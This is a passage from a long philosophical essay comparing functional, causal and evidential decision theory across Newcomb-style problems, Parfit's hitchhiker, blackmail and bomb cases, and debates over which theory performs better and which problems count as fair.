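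However, the post stipulates that the simulator is wrong whenever the gene test is. A reader on LessWrong points out that this simulator would still forecast two-boxing for the convinced carrier, so it isn't following her reasoning, and FDT recommends taking two boxes against both predictors. FDT has a reason to distinguish the predictors if their forecasts have merely happened to agree so far, because they could still differ in a later case. If the forecasts would agree whatever she concluded, the simulation is in effect a gene test, and FDT treats it as one.

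This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it is hard for the agent to apply. She can't work out which kind of predictor she faces from its record, however long, because she has to know what it would have forecast in cases that never arose.

The researcher Abram Demski notes in a reply to MacAskill that causalists are in a similar position, since CDT can give different advice in two problems with identical statistics if the causes differ. Only an evidentialist can object in general to advice that changes while the evidence stays the same.

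### Predictors that use both methods

Suppose that the simulator does follow the agent's reasoning, and that *r* is the chance that its signal arrives before the gene-reader's. One-boxing gains her $1,994 if the simulator's signal is first and costs her $1,000 if it isn't. She should one-box when 1,994*r* is greater than 1,000 × (1 − *r*), or when *r* is above about 33.4%. As *r* rises, the values of the two acts change smoothly, and only their ranking switches abruptly. Another of MacAskill's readers compares this to choosing between two hotels. If the price of one rises gradually, at some point an extra penny makes the guest choose the other.

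This answers MacAskill where chance determines which method is used, but his series consists of single predictors that follow the agent's reasoning to varying degrees. One might start from her nationality and then adjust for the arguments she finds convincing. Another might rely on her past choices. A different output from her current algorithm would also have changed those choices if she used the same algorithm to make them, but not if she has since changed how she decides.

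Even nationality might involve some logical dependence. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, that the tale is connected with why they two-box, and that the agent is one of these readers. If she had one-boxed, the other readers might have one-boxed too, though perhaps not enough of them to change the forecast. To apply the calculation with *r* to such cases, she needs to know how likely the forecast is to change with her conclusion.

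### Brothers, near copies and model versions

Bentham's Bulldog argues that for most pairs of algorithms, there is no fact about whether one would have given a different output if the other had, impossibly, done so. For example, the players in a prisoner's dilemma might be an agent and her brother, an agent and an almost exact copy of her, or Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, successive versions of a language model. A footnote to the post makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated.

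Using the correlation between outputs to decide which systems run the same algorithm would turn FDT into a form of EDT, which would have people give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because the problem could include a program that checks for the lesion, then damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity that goes beyond correlation but excludes irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared sense of humour. The post concludes that no such measure exists, and that FDT yields no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

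*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a related conclusion within FDT's own framework. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will take different shortcuts, so each approximation needs its own node in the graph. An FDT agent decides by setting her own node, which leaves her near twin's node unchanged, so she defects. If she instead uses the probability that her twin cooperates given that she does, a strong enough resemblance is a reason to cooperate.

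With the payoffs used earlier, an FDT agent would cooperate if she thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that she and her near twin ran the same algorithm. The post replies that there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and that the slightest difference breaks the link between their choices. It also points out that Soares and Levinstein have their agent cooperate with someone running "a close approximation" of her algorithm, but don't explain why an approximation is enough.

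But exact identity can't always be necessary. A defender of FDT replying to Bentham's Bulldog describes twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room, who run on programming languages that differ only in swapping upper-case and lower-case letters. Exchanging "red" and "blue" and translating the code turns any record of the first twin's computation into a valid record of the second's, so if the first cooperates, the second provably does too. This method extends FDT to algorithms that translate step by step into each other, but not obviously to brothers or successive language models, whose reasoning differs in ways nobody can write down as a translation.

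Demski suggests that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. An agent could then estimate how closely a near copy's choice would follow hers. She can correct her estimate of how often two models make the same choice by observing them, and researchers have measured cooperation between similar language models. But it is unclear how she could correct her estimate of what one model would have done if the other's fixed output had been different.

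### Relying only on matches that someone has checked

A July 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. It treats them as equivalent only where someone can build the equivalence or test it. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it. This is her default.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process under some relabelling of inputs and outputs.
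3. For each match, she finds the best rule for choosing, on the assumption that adopting it also sets the matching process. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats the default. If none does, she follows CDT.

Two functions match if relabelling the input and then running the second function gives the same result as running the first and then relabelling its output. For MacAskill's calculators, the relabelling keeps the inputs the same and changes the sign of the outputs. The match may cover only the inputs that matter. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but differently to everything else.

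The agent uses ordinary methods to find which systems run the same algorithm. She can compare their code, feed both systems many inputs while trying to make them disagree, or run randomised trials on a supposed predictor. She only needs to find matches that she could gain from acting on, so she can ignore a system such as the US economy until someone shows her a match there.

An agent who follows this proposal one-boxes against a simulator and cooperates with a copy of herself, but smokes in the smoking lesion problem. She two-boxes against a predictor that reads a gene, because no test would show the gene changing with her decision. She usually two-boxes against a shrewd human judge too. If she is clever enough to detect when she is inside a simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes outside. Her choice therefore switches more than once as predictors and agents become more capable, which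 is an accepted consequence of the proposal.

In the original Newcomb problem, one-boxing beats the default, as intended, only if the agent values the default while expecting to follow it, which makes it worth about $1,000. If she is already confident that she will one-box, she also thinks the box is full, so under CDT she values taking both boxes at about $1,001,000, and one-boxing fails to beat the default.

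Under pragmatic FDT, the right choice depends on how well the agent can find matches, as well as on the situation and her goals, so two agents with the same goals may rightly choose differently when facing the same predictor. An agent also ignores any real dependence she can't detect, and she then has the same problems as CDT, such as paying for boxes that are probably empty. For near copies and successive model versions, she can rely on a match only over the range she has tested, and a rare problem like Newcomb's may lie outside it.

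The proposal also still relies on the disputed counterfactual, because in step 3 the agent assumes that choosing a rule for herself also sets it for the matching process. Tests can show that two processes give the same outputs, but a two-boxer can accept every result and still hold the matching process's output fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

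## Choosing after seeing the forecast

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher's *Good and Real*, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, so she knows what the predictor did. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that she will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. Otherwise it leaves the second box empty.

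An agent who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. A CDT agent takes both, as she would if the box were opaque. An EDT agent also takes both, although she would one-box if she couldn't see inside. Her only reason to one-box was that doing so would be evidence that the box was full, and now she can see that it is. A competent predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories almost always find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. An FDT agent takes only one box, even when she sees the million.

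Some people who one-box in the original problem accept this. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers among the undergraduates he taught were evidentialists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasons for one-boxing also applied to transparent boxes.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure but without boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

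A CDT agent refuses to pay once she is in the city, because she has nothing more to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that she has survived and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, and the driver nearly always gives her a lift.

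| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets the lift or the full box, gives up $1,000** | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Gets the lift or the full box, keeps $1,000** | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| **Gets no lift, or an empty box** | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each hitchhiker figure is $1,001,000 lower than the one beside it, and this constant difference doesn't change which choice is better. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also treats an agent who sees two full boxes as in the same position as a hitchhiker who has reached town.

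Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this comes from how the stories are told. One describes money in plain view and the other a death in the desert, and refusing to pay also betrays someone who saved the agent's life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But a causalist can easily explain the difference by pointing to the betrayal. Anyone who would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a promise should pay the driver, whichever theory she follows, so the transparent boxes are the cleaner test.

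### What the observation changes

A CDT or EDT agent who sees a full box first discards every possibility in which it is empty, then compares her acts across the possibilities that remain. An FDT agent instead uses the observation as the input x in FDT(P, G, x), which identifies the node of her graph that she is setting.

The agent's graph of the transparent problem has one node for her algorithm's output when she sees that the second box is full and another for its output when she sees that it is empty. The forecast depends on the "full" node. The forecast then determines what she sees, and therefore which node controls her act. After seeing the million, she sets the "full" node to each act in turn. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty.

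- F(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- F(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She therefore takes one box. In the second sum, she gives a 99% weight to the box being empty, even though she can see that it is full. She still believes what she sees, and if asked, she would say that the box held a million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined situations to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to rank outputs and then throws away. They hold that if she had acted differently, she might have seen something different.

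Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this is no longer a way of asking what would happen if she performed the act. In nearly all the situations averaged to get the $11,000, she never faces two full boxes, so she never performs the act she is evaluating. But "if she were to do A, she would do A" is trivially true in English. He recommends that FDT's defenders stop making claims about what would happen if she took both boxes, and talk only about what would happen if FDT's output were "both boxes". This seems right, and it leaves the calculation unchanged, but it makes FDT harder to present as a better answer to the ordinary question "what if I did this?"

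### Choosing a whole policy

The calculation above selects one act for one observation. An agent could instead choose a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make, and then look up the act for what she sees. With two observations and two acts, there are four policies. The best is to take only the million if it is there and the $1,000 if it isn't, which again averages $990,010.

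The policy version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, has a single node, FDT(P, G), whose value is the whole policy. As far as they could tell, the two versions differ only in problems with several agents. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes such a problem.

A thousand identical agents follow the same deterministic decision procedure and can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one of them volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. Volunteers never get anything, and each agent cares only about her own money. If all of them also observe the same things, they all do the same. They lose $1 each if they volunteer and nothing if they don't, so nobody volunteers under any of the three theories. (If they could randomise, FDT agents would each volunteer with a small probability. The best is about 0.7%, which earns them about $992,000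 each on average.)

If each agent learns her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000, but the payoffs stay the same, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. An FDT agent who chooses acts probably doesn't either, although loops doesn't state this with certainty. Agent 1 and agent 2 have different inputs, so their acts come from different nodes. If agent 1 sets only her own node, the other 999 nodes stay as they are, and volunteering can only cost her money.

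An FDT agent who chooses a policy does so before taking her number into account. Under the policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", she has 999 chances in 1,000 of getting the million and one chance in 1,000 of losing a dollar, an average of just under $999,000. No policy does better, but 999 others do equally well, each with a different volunteer. FDT as published has no rule for breaking such a tie. These agents all break it the same way because their procedures are identical, so exactly one of them volunteers. Agents who followed FDT but broke ties differently might end up with several volunteers or none. A reader of the post doubts that a good decision theory should break ties arbitrarily, since FDT is supposed to choose for reasons.

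The agent who volunteers gets nothing for her dollar. The policy was good for her only on average over the numbers she might have had, and she now knows her number. If she had learned it before being offered the chance to become an FDT agent, she would have declined. Choosing policies therefore requires more of an agent than one-boxing with transparent boxes, where her own output helped put the million in front of her, whereas the volunteer's output gets other people paid.

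### Mechanical blackmail

In XOR blackmail, paying had no effect on the termites, so CDT and FDT agents both refused. They choose differently when paying would prevent the harm.

A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

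CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. An FDT agent treats the forecast as depending on how her algorithm responds to the letter. If she would refuse to pay, a perfect predictor would never have sent the letter, so she refuses and never receives one.

Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly predicts payment from someone who would refuse, and assume that she always blackmails payers. The expected losses are

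- refusing: *e* × 1,000,000
- paying: 1,000

and an FDT agent refuses when *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so she refuses. She does so even when the letter has arrived, she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and refusing will now cost her the full million. At 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second error rate as 0.011%, but refusing would then lose only $110 and she would still refuse.)

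Schwarz considers a blackmailer who asks for only $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He thinks the victim should obviously pay, and that it doesn't matter whether a different sort of person would have avoided the demand: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." One reader objected that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses the $1 demand only when the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that his example only needs a blackmailer that reliable. The reader is right that FDT doesn't recommend refusing every demand, but it still recommends refusing in the case Schwarz finds absurd.

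### The bomb

MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the consequences of bad luck more severe. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor was wrong once in a trillion trillion times and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

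CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her output were Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 billion, the risk of burning under a policy of taking Left costs her a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average. Right would look better to her only if burning were worse than losing $100 trillion trillion.

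MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows exactly what state the world is in and what each act will bring, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone who leaves $1,000 beside a million she can see also violates the principle, as does a hitchhiker who pays after reaching the city. The bomb makes the same disagreement much more vivid, because a person may accept losing $1,000 for the sake of a good policy and still be unable to believe that choosing to burn could be rational.

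Demski replies that, by the odds given in the story, someone who would take Left has one chance in a trillion trillion of seeing the bomb and otherwise saves $100. He compares an agent who does see it to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler learns the result after placing her bet, while the agent can still take Right after seeing the bomb. The comparison therefore works only for someone who already thinks the agent should act on the odds from before she looked.

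MacAskill also applied the standard of earlier odds to an ordinary choice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that she should use those beliefs to select a policy, and the best policy is to taste both and eat whichever one she likes. Acting on a policy usually means acting on the evidence, but the two differ when someone else has responded to what the agent would do on seeing that evidence, as the predictor has here.

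Another reply depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its choice came from the node for "no bomb", and what the agent does when she sees a bomb did not influence the forecast, so an FDT agent takes Right. If the simulation saw the bomb and the note, an agent who sees them can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that if she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because her choice matters to her only if she is real.

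If the agent does care about the real participant, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing, CDT has two stable answers. An agent who expects to take Right is about equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would save the real participant $100 if the agent is simulated but burn the agent to death if she is real, so she takes Right. An agent who is sure she would take Left can reason that the real participant almost never sees a bomb. Since she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and Left is safe. The possibility of being simulated makes taking Left less mad than it sounds, but it doesn't justify FDT's advice when the predictor works without a conscious simulation.

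### The procreation case

FDT's advice in the bomb case turns out badly only once in a trillion trillion times, but Schwarz describes another case in which it turns out badly for every FDT agent who faces it. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends that he have children.

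Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose a life without children is worth 100 to the man, a life with them is worth 10, and never existing is worth 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's decision came from the same algorithm with the same inputs, and assume his father would otherwise have had him.

- F(have children) = 10
- F(decline) = (1 − *r*) × 100

FDT recommends having children if *r* is above 90%. A CDT agent compares 100 with 10 and declines, since he exists either way.

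One of Schwarz's readers argued that the story is incoherent because the father would also have needed a reason to make himself miserable, as would the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and so had no children. But Schwarz requires only that the man has reason to *believe* this about his father. The family line could have begun with someone who wrongly believed it, had children because of it, and passed on both the belief and the algorithm.

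Another reader complained that the case gives the two agents different payoffs, because declining means a good life for the CDT agent and no life for the FDT agent. The complaint has some merit, since the CDT agent does well only because his father didn't follow CDT. A father who did would also have declined, and the agent wouldn't exist. But whoever is choosing has already been born, so an FDT agent gives up 90 units to avoid a loss he knows he has escaped. Demski's point about long odds doesn't justify that choice.

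### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments for ignoring what the agent has already escaped or secured. The first starts from what she would have wanted beforehand. If a CDT or EDT agent learns that she will face the transparent boxes before the predictor has examined her, she will want to bind herself to leaving the $1,000. On the figures above, this raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 for it. The hitchhiker would pay the same amount to make her promise binding. They argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, predictably performing the act without the binding should be rational too. Acting without the binding also costs nothing and requires no advance notice.

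Critics of CDT also argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop using CDT for predictions not yet made but keep it for those already made. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent could bind herself to one-boxing. She would later carry out that plan like an automaton, without *deciding* to one-box. On his view, it can be rational to become someone who will leave the $1,000 behind, but leaving it is never a rational decision. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* reads FDT as a theory about which commitments to make, and this reading would remove much of the conflict.

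Schwarz also doubts that an agent should commit herself before she knows which problem she will face. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, but those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, while those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. A reader replied that people often trust those who seem trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That is a sensible reason to become trustworthy, but it depends on what the world is like, so it can't show that paying the driver would be rational in every world.

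### Paying not to look

The argument from the value of information applies mainly to EDT. It holds that information should never make a rational agent worse off, since she can always ignore it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box. Suppose the predictor forecasts her final choice with 99% accuracy. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the opaque box will then very likely be empty. Looking is therefore worth $11,000 to her and not looking is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside.

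A CDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she takes both boxes with or without it. An FDT agent doesn't need it when the boxes are transparent, because she leaves the $1,000 whenever she sees the million. Seeing the boxes is worth $10 to her on average, since she can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left the second box empty. Evidentialists can answer that the predictor makes information harmful to an EDT agent by responding to how she would use it. This explains why she wants the blindfold, but she could have ignored what she saw instead of paying not to see it.

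Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments rest on the fact that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz and MacAskill can grant that someone who would leave the $1,000 is more likely to find the million, and that committing to leave it beforehand would be wise. They deny that this gives an agent who made no such commitment, and can already see what is in the boxes, any reason to leave the $1,000. They think she should disregard the situations that her observation has ruled out. An FDT agent considers those situations because how she would respond to the observation helped determine whether she would make it. Schwarz concedes about his $1 blackmail case, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

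## How to judge which decision theory does better

Average winnings seem like a neutral way to compare decision theories. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. Two-boxers accept these figures, and one-boxers ask them why they win less if two-boxing is rational.

However, comparing averages in this way also counts against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where people who refrain end up better off than smokers by the same $979,000. Hardly anyone except a committed evidentialist takes this as a reason to refrain. So someone who one-boxes because one-boxers are richer, but would also smoke, has to explain why the averages matter in one problem and not in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by comparing kinds of agent instead of acts. They ask how much utility an agent would get on average if she faced each problem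 repeatedly, and they expect an agent who takes one box and smokes to do best.

### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Joyce, defending CDT in 1999, replied that one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. He added that the two groups have different options. When the prediction is right, a one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000. Only the two-boxer takes the larger sum available to her. Joyce argues that a two-boxer can wish she were the one-boxing type because she wants the one-boxer's options, without endorsing the one-boxer's choice.

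Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward bad reasoning. They think this may explain why a theory does well in one problem when there is separate evidence against it, such as the evidence they think the smoking lesion provides against EDT. But this explanation can't be the whole case against a theory that recommends one-boxing, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. They also point out that anyone who will predictably take one box gets the million, whether she follows FDT or a superstition.

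This answers the charge of irrationality but not the point about opportunities. A causalist can still say that a proper comparison of two choices gives both choosers the same options. The one-boxer's best answer is that the agent's own way of choosing determined which options she got. That is true if the predictor modelled her reasoning. If it read a gene instead, she got her options by luck, much like an inheritance, and Joyce's reply seems right.

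### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every problem. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and her payoff depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem.

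They test this idea on a deliberately absurd rule, alphabetical decision theory, which picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. The rule usually does badly, but it does very well if a predictor rewards its followers and punishes everyone else. That problem is unfair because it punishes someone who performs the same act for a different reason. Suppose the predictor instead rewards anyone it expects to perform the alphabetically first act. The problem is then fair but no longer favours the rule, since an EDT or FDT agent would also perform that act if the reward were large enough.

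The definition also excludes a law that fines followers of a named theory, and Schwarz's vengeful demon, who fills the box according to what people would do in some other problem. Whether the definition includes Newcomb's problem is less clear. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the answer varies with what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causalist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT".

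CDT also has a class of problems on which no theory does better, those where payoffs depend only on acts the agent actually performs and never on forecasts of them. A two-boxer can call these the fair problems, since it sounds reasonable to hold people responsible only for what they have done. Each side would define fairness differently, so the definition can't settle which theory is best.

### A problem for every theory to lose

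In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a difficulty for their definition of fairness. In their example, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to the FDT agent, even though it punishes people only for their acts. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent, but they don't know a principled way to convert one game into the other.

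Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build such a problem against any theory. An agent who knows the full setup may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if the target theory permits taking it in this very problem, and otherwise holds $2,000.

| | Theory recommends the transparent box | Theory recommends the opaque box |
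|---|---|---|
| **Someone who follows the theory** | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Someone who does the opposite** | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If the theory permits either box, the opaque box is empty, and a follower who picks it does worse than someone who always takes the transparent one. Amending the theory to handle this problem doesn't help, because one can then apply the recipe to the amended theory.

An FDT agent who faces the version aimed at FDT takes the transparent box, because the opaque box would be empty if her algorithm's output were "opaque". She gets $1,000. A CDT agent who has worked out what FDT recommends takes the opaque box and gets $2,000.

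Joyce's point about opportunities doesn't apply here, because both agents find the same boxes with the same contents. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what the theory recommends, which its followers must be able to do anyway, and doesn't have to predict the agent.

Skalse says that calling the problem unfair requires a principle for excluding it, and the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes. One could also argue that the two agents face different problems. Their surroundings and observations are identical, but an agent who knows that she follows the target theory has different beliefs about what each choice would indicate. By this standard, an EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories also face different problems in Newcomb's case, because each can predict her own choice and infer what is probably in the box. A one-boxer who uses this defence can therefore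 no longer rely on her original comparison of the agents' wealth.

Skalse also considers the reply that the theory is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. This seems a natural reply for a defender of FDT. But someone who follows a different theory is surely right to take the $2,000, so the rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. The reply would also mean accepting what two-boxers have always said, that a theory can be right even though its followers end up poorer than other people in the same situation.

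### Acts, dispositions, policies and theories

Which decision theory does better in Newcomb's problem depends on whether we judge acts, dispositions, policies, or theories learned by a whole population. An act is what the agent does once the boxes are in front of her. A disposition is her tendency to choose one way, whether or not she ever decided to have it. A policy is a way of choosing that she adopts at a particular time.

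Suppose one predictor models the agent's reasoning, and another sorts people into groups and uses current figures to predict that each person will do what most of her group does. Both start out 99% accurate.

| What to compare | Predictor models her reasoning | Predictor goes by her group |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts, with the box's contents held fixed** | two-boxing, by $1,000 | two-boxing, by $1,000 |
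| **People with each disposition** | one-boxing, by $979,000 | one-boxing, by $979,000 |
| **Policies she alone adopts before the forecast** | one-boxing, by $979,000 | two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| **Rules that everyone learns before the forecast** | one-boxing, by $979,000 | one-boxing, by $999,000 |

When the predictor relies on figures for an agent's group, changing her own policy doesn't change the forecast, because one person hardly affects those figures. If everyone in the group learned to take one box, the figures would change and everyone would find the million. Each person could then get another $1,000 by taking both boxes, as long as few others did.

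Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. The engineer should consider how the rule affects which problems the agent meets, such as how often people try to blackmail it. FDT might do well by this test, though not in a world where someone offers FDT agents only bad options. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. If it valued its twin's money as much as its own, it would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and if it were proud enough, it would refuse to pay a blackmailer. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

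Schwarz's design shows that an agent doesn't need FDT to cooperate. But the design works by changing what the agent wants, so it doesn't help a selfish agent get what she already wants. In the comments on his post, Schwarz says he would rather judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. For example, an agent who can already see a million dollars gets more by taking both boxes. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

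Some critics of FDT say that decision theory is about which acts are rational, and that it's a separate question which dispositions to have or how to program an AI system. This describes most of the philosophical literature well enough. It also means that we can't infer that one-boxing is rational directly from the fact that one-boxers end up richer. But it doesn't show that two-boxing is rational. FDT's defenders also make a claim about acts, that the rational act is the best output for the agent's algorithm to have, and choosing what to call "decision theory" can't refute that claim.

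### FDT as a theory of commitment

A proposal from August 2026 accepts the critics' division but treats FDT as a theory of commitment, which tells an agent which future acts she should bind herself to. CDT or EDT may still be right about which acts are rational. The agent should make one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. If a driver later rescues her from the desert because she is someone who keeps this commitment, she pays him, even though she may think that paying is irrational.

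According to the proposal, this gives the same practical advice as FDT, even about the bomb, without implying that the past can change or that burning to death could be a rational choice. It makes the advice easier to understand, because people already do things like get up early out of some loyalty to a decision they made the night before. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment if it meant dying is a psychological question.

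The proposal leaves the problem of logical counterfactuals unsolved. To know what it would have been good to commit to, an agent must still work out whether a near copy's choice, or a predictor's forecast, would have been different if she had chosen differently. The proposal treats this as a separate problem.

The proposal also seems to differ from FDT about agents who have made no commitment. Suppose a predictor scanned someone's brain yesterday, and she first hears about Newcomb's problem today. FDT recommends taking one box. A commitment made today comes too late to affect what is in that box, so she has no commitment-based reason to one-box. The proposal's answer is that almost nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter. That is true of ordinary life, but Newcomb's problem stipulates such a predictor.

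### Imposing a theory on everyone

In June 2026, Sjölander complained that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance, and proposed an exact measure. A theory's score is the average utility people would get if a policy-maker used education or regulation to make everyone follow it.

Sjölander's definitions separate what is true of the population from what each agent believes about it. Each agent applies her theory using her own beliefs:

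- Under EDT, she chooses the act whose performers have the highest average utility.
- Under CDT, she chooses the act that would produce the highest average utility if an intervention made everyone perform it.
- Under personal decision theory, which is new, she chooses the act that would give *her* the highest utility.

Suppose smoking would make 60% of people better off and 40% worse off, by equal amounts. If everyone followed CDT in this sense, everyone would smoke, including the 40% it harms. If everyone followed personal decision theory, only the 60% who benefit would smoke.

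Sjölander proves that, under two assumptions, personal decision theory scores at least as high as any other theory, and CDT scores at least as high as EDT. The assumptions are that agents are right about whatever their own theory requires them to estimate, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform.

The result about personal decision theory depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct. An agent who is right about exactly what each act would bring her has no uncertainty left, so nobody can improve on her choice. The CDT agents in the comparison know only population averages, whereas most causalists would let an agent use anything she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some writers had something like personal decision theory in mind when they wrote about CDT.

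In Newcomb's problem, a person's theory may affect the forecast as well as her act. This breaks the other assumption, so the optimality result doesn't apply. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely a two-boxing forecast would be if the policy-maker imposed CDT instead of EDT. Then

CDT's score − EDT's score = 1,000 − Δ × 1,000,000

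and CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. An EDT agent compares the same figure with the gap between *a* and *b*, the chances that the box is full given each act. But that gap measures what her act indicates about the box, while Δ measures what would happen to the forecasts if people changed their theory. If the predictor reads a gene, the gap may be 0.98 while Δ is 0, and CDT scores $1,000 more. If the forecast always follows the theory, Δ is 1 and EDT scores $999,000 more.

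Sjölander doesn't score FDT separately. If we also assume that forecasts depend only on which act a theory recommends, any theory that always recommends taking one box scores the same as EDT. A theory that randomises can score higher if a small chance of two-boxing barely affects the forecast, as when Neal's predictor goes by the majority of three simulations.

This measure makes the dispute over populations precise, and the answer rightly depends on how the predictor works. But it only assesses which decision theory a policy-maker should promote, so a two-boxer could agree that schools should teach one-boxing and still take both boxes when her own turn came.

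### Letting the theories compete

An earlier attempt, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), used simulated evolution. Agents who earned more were more likely to leave copies of themselves and less likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% changed type at random.

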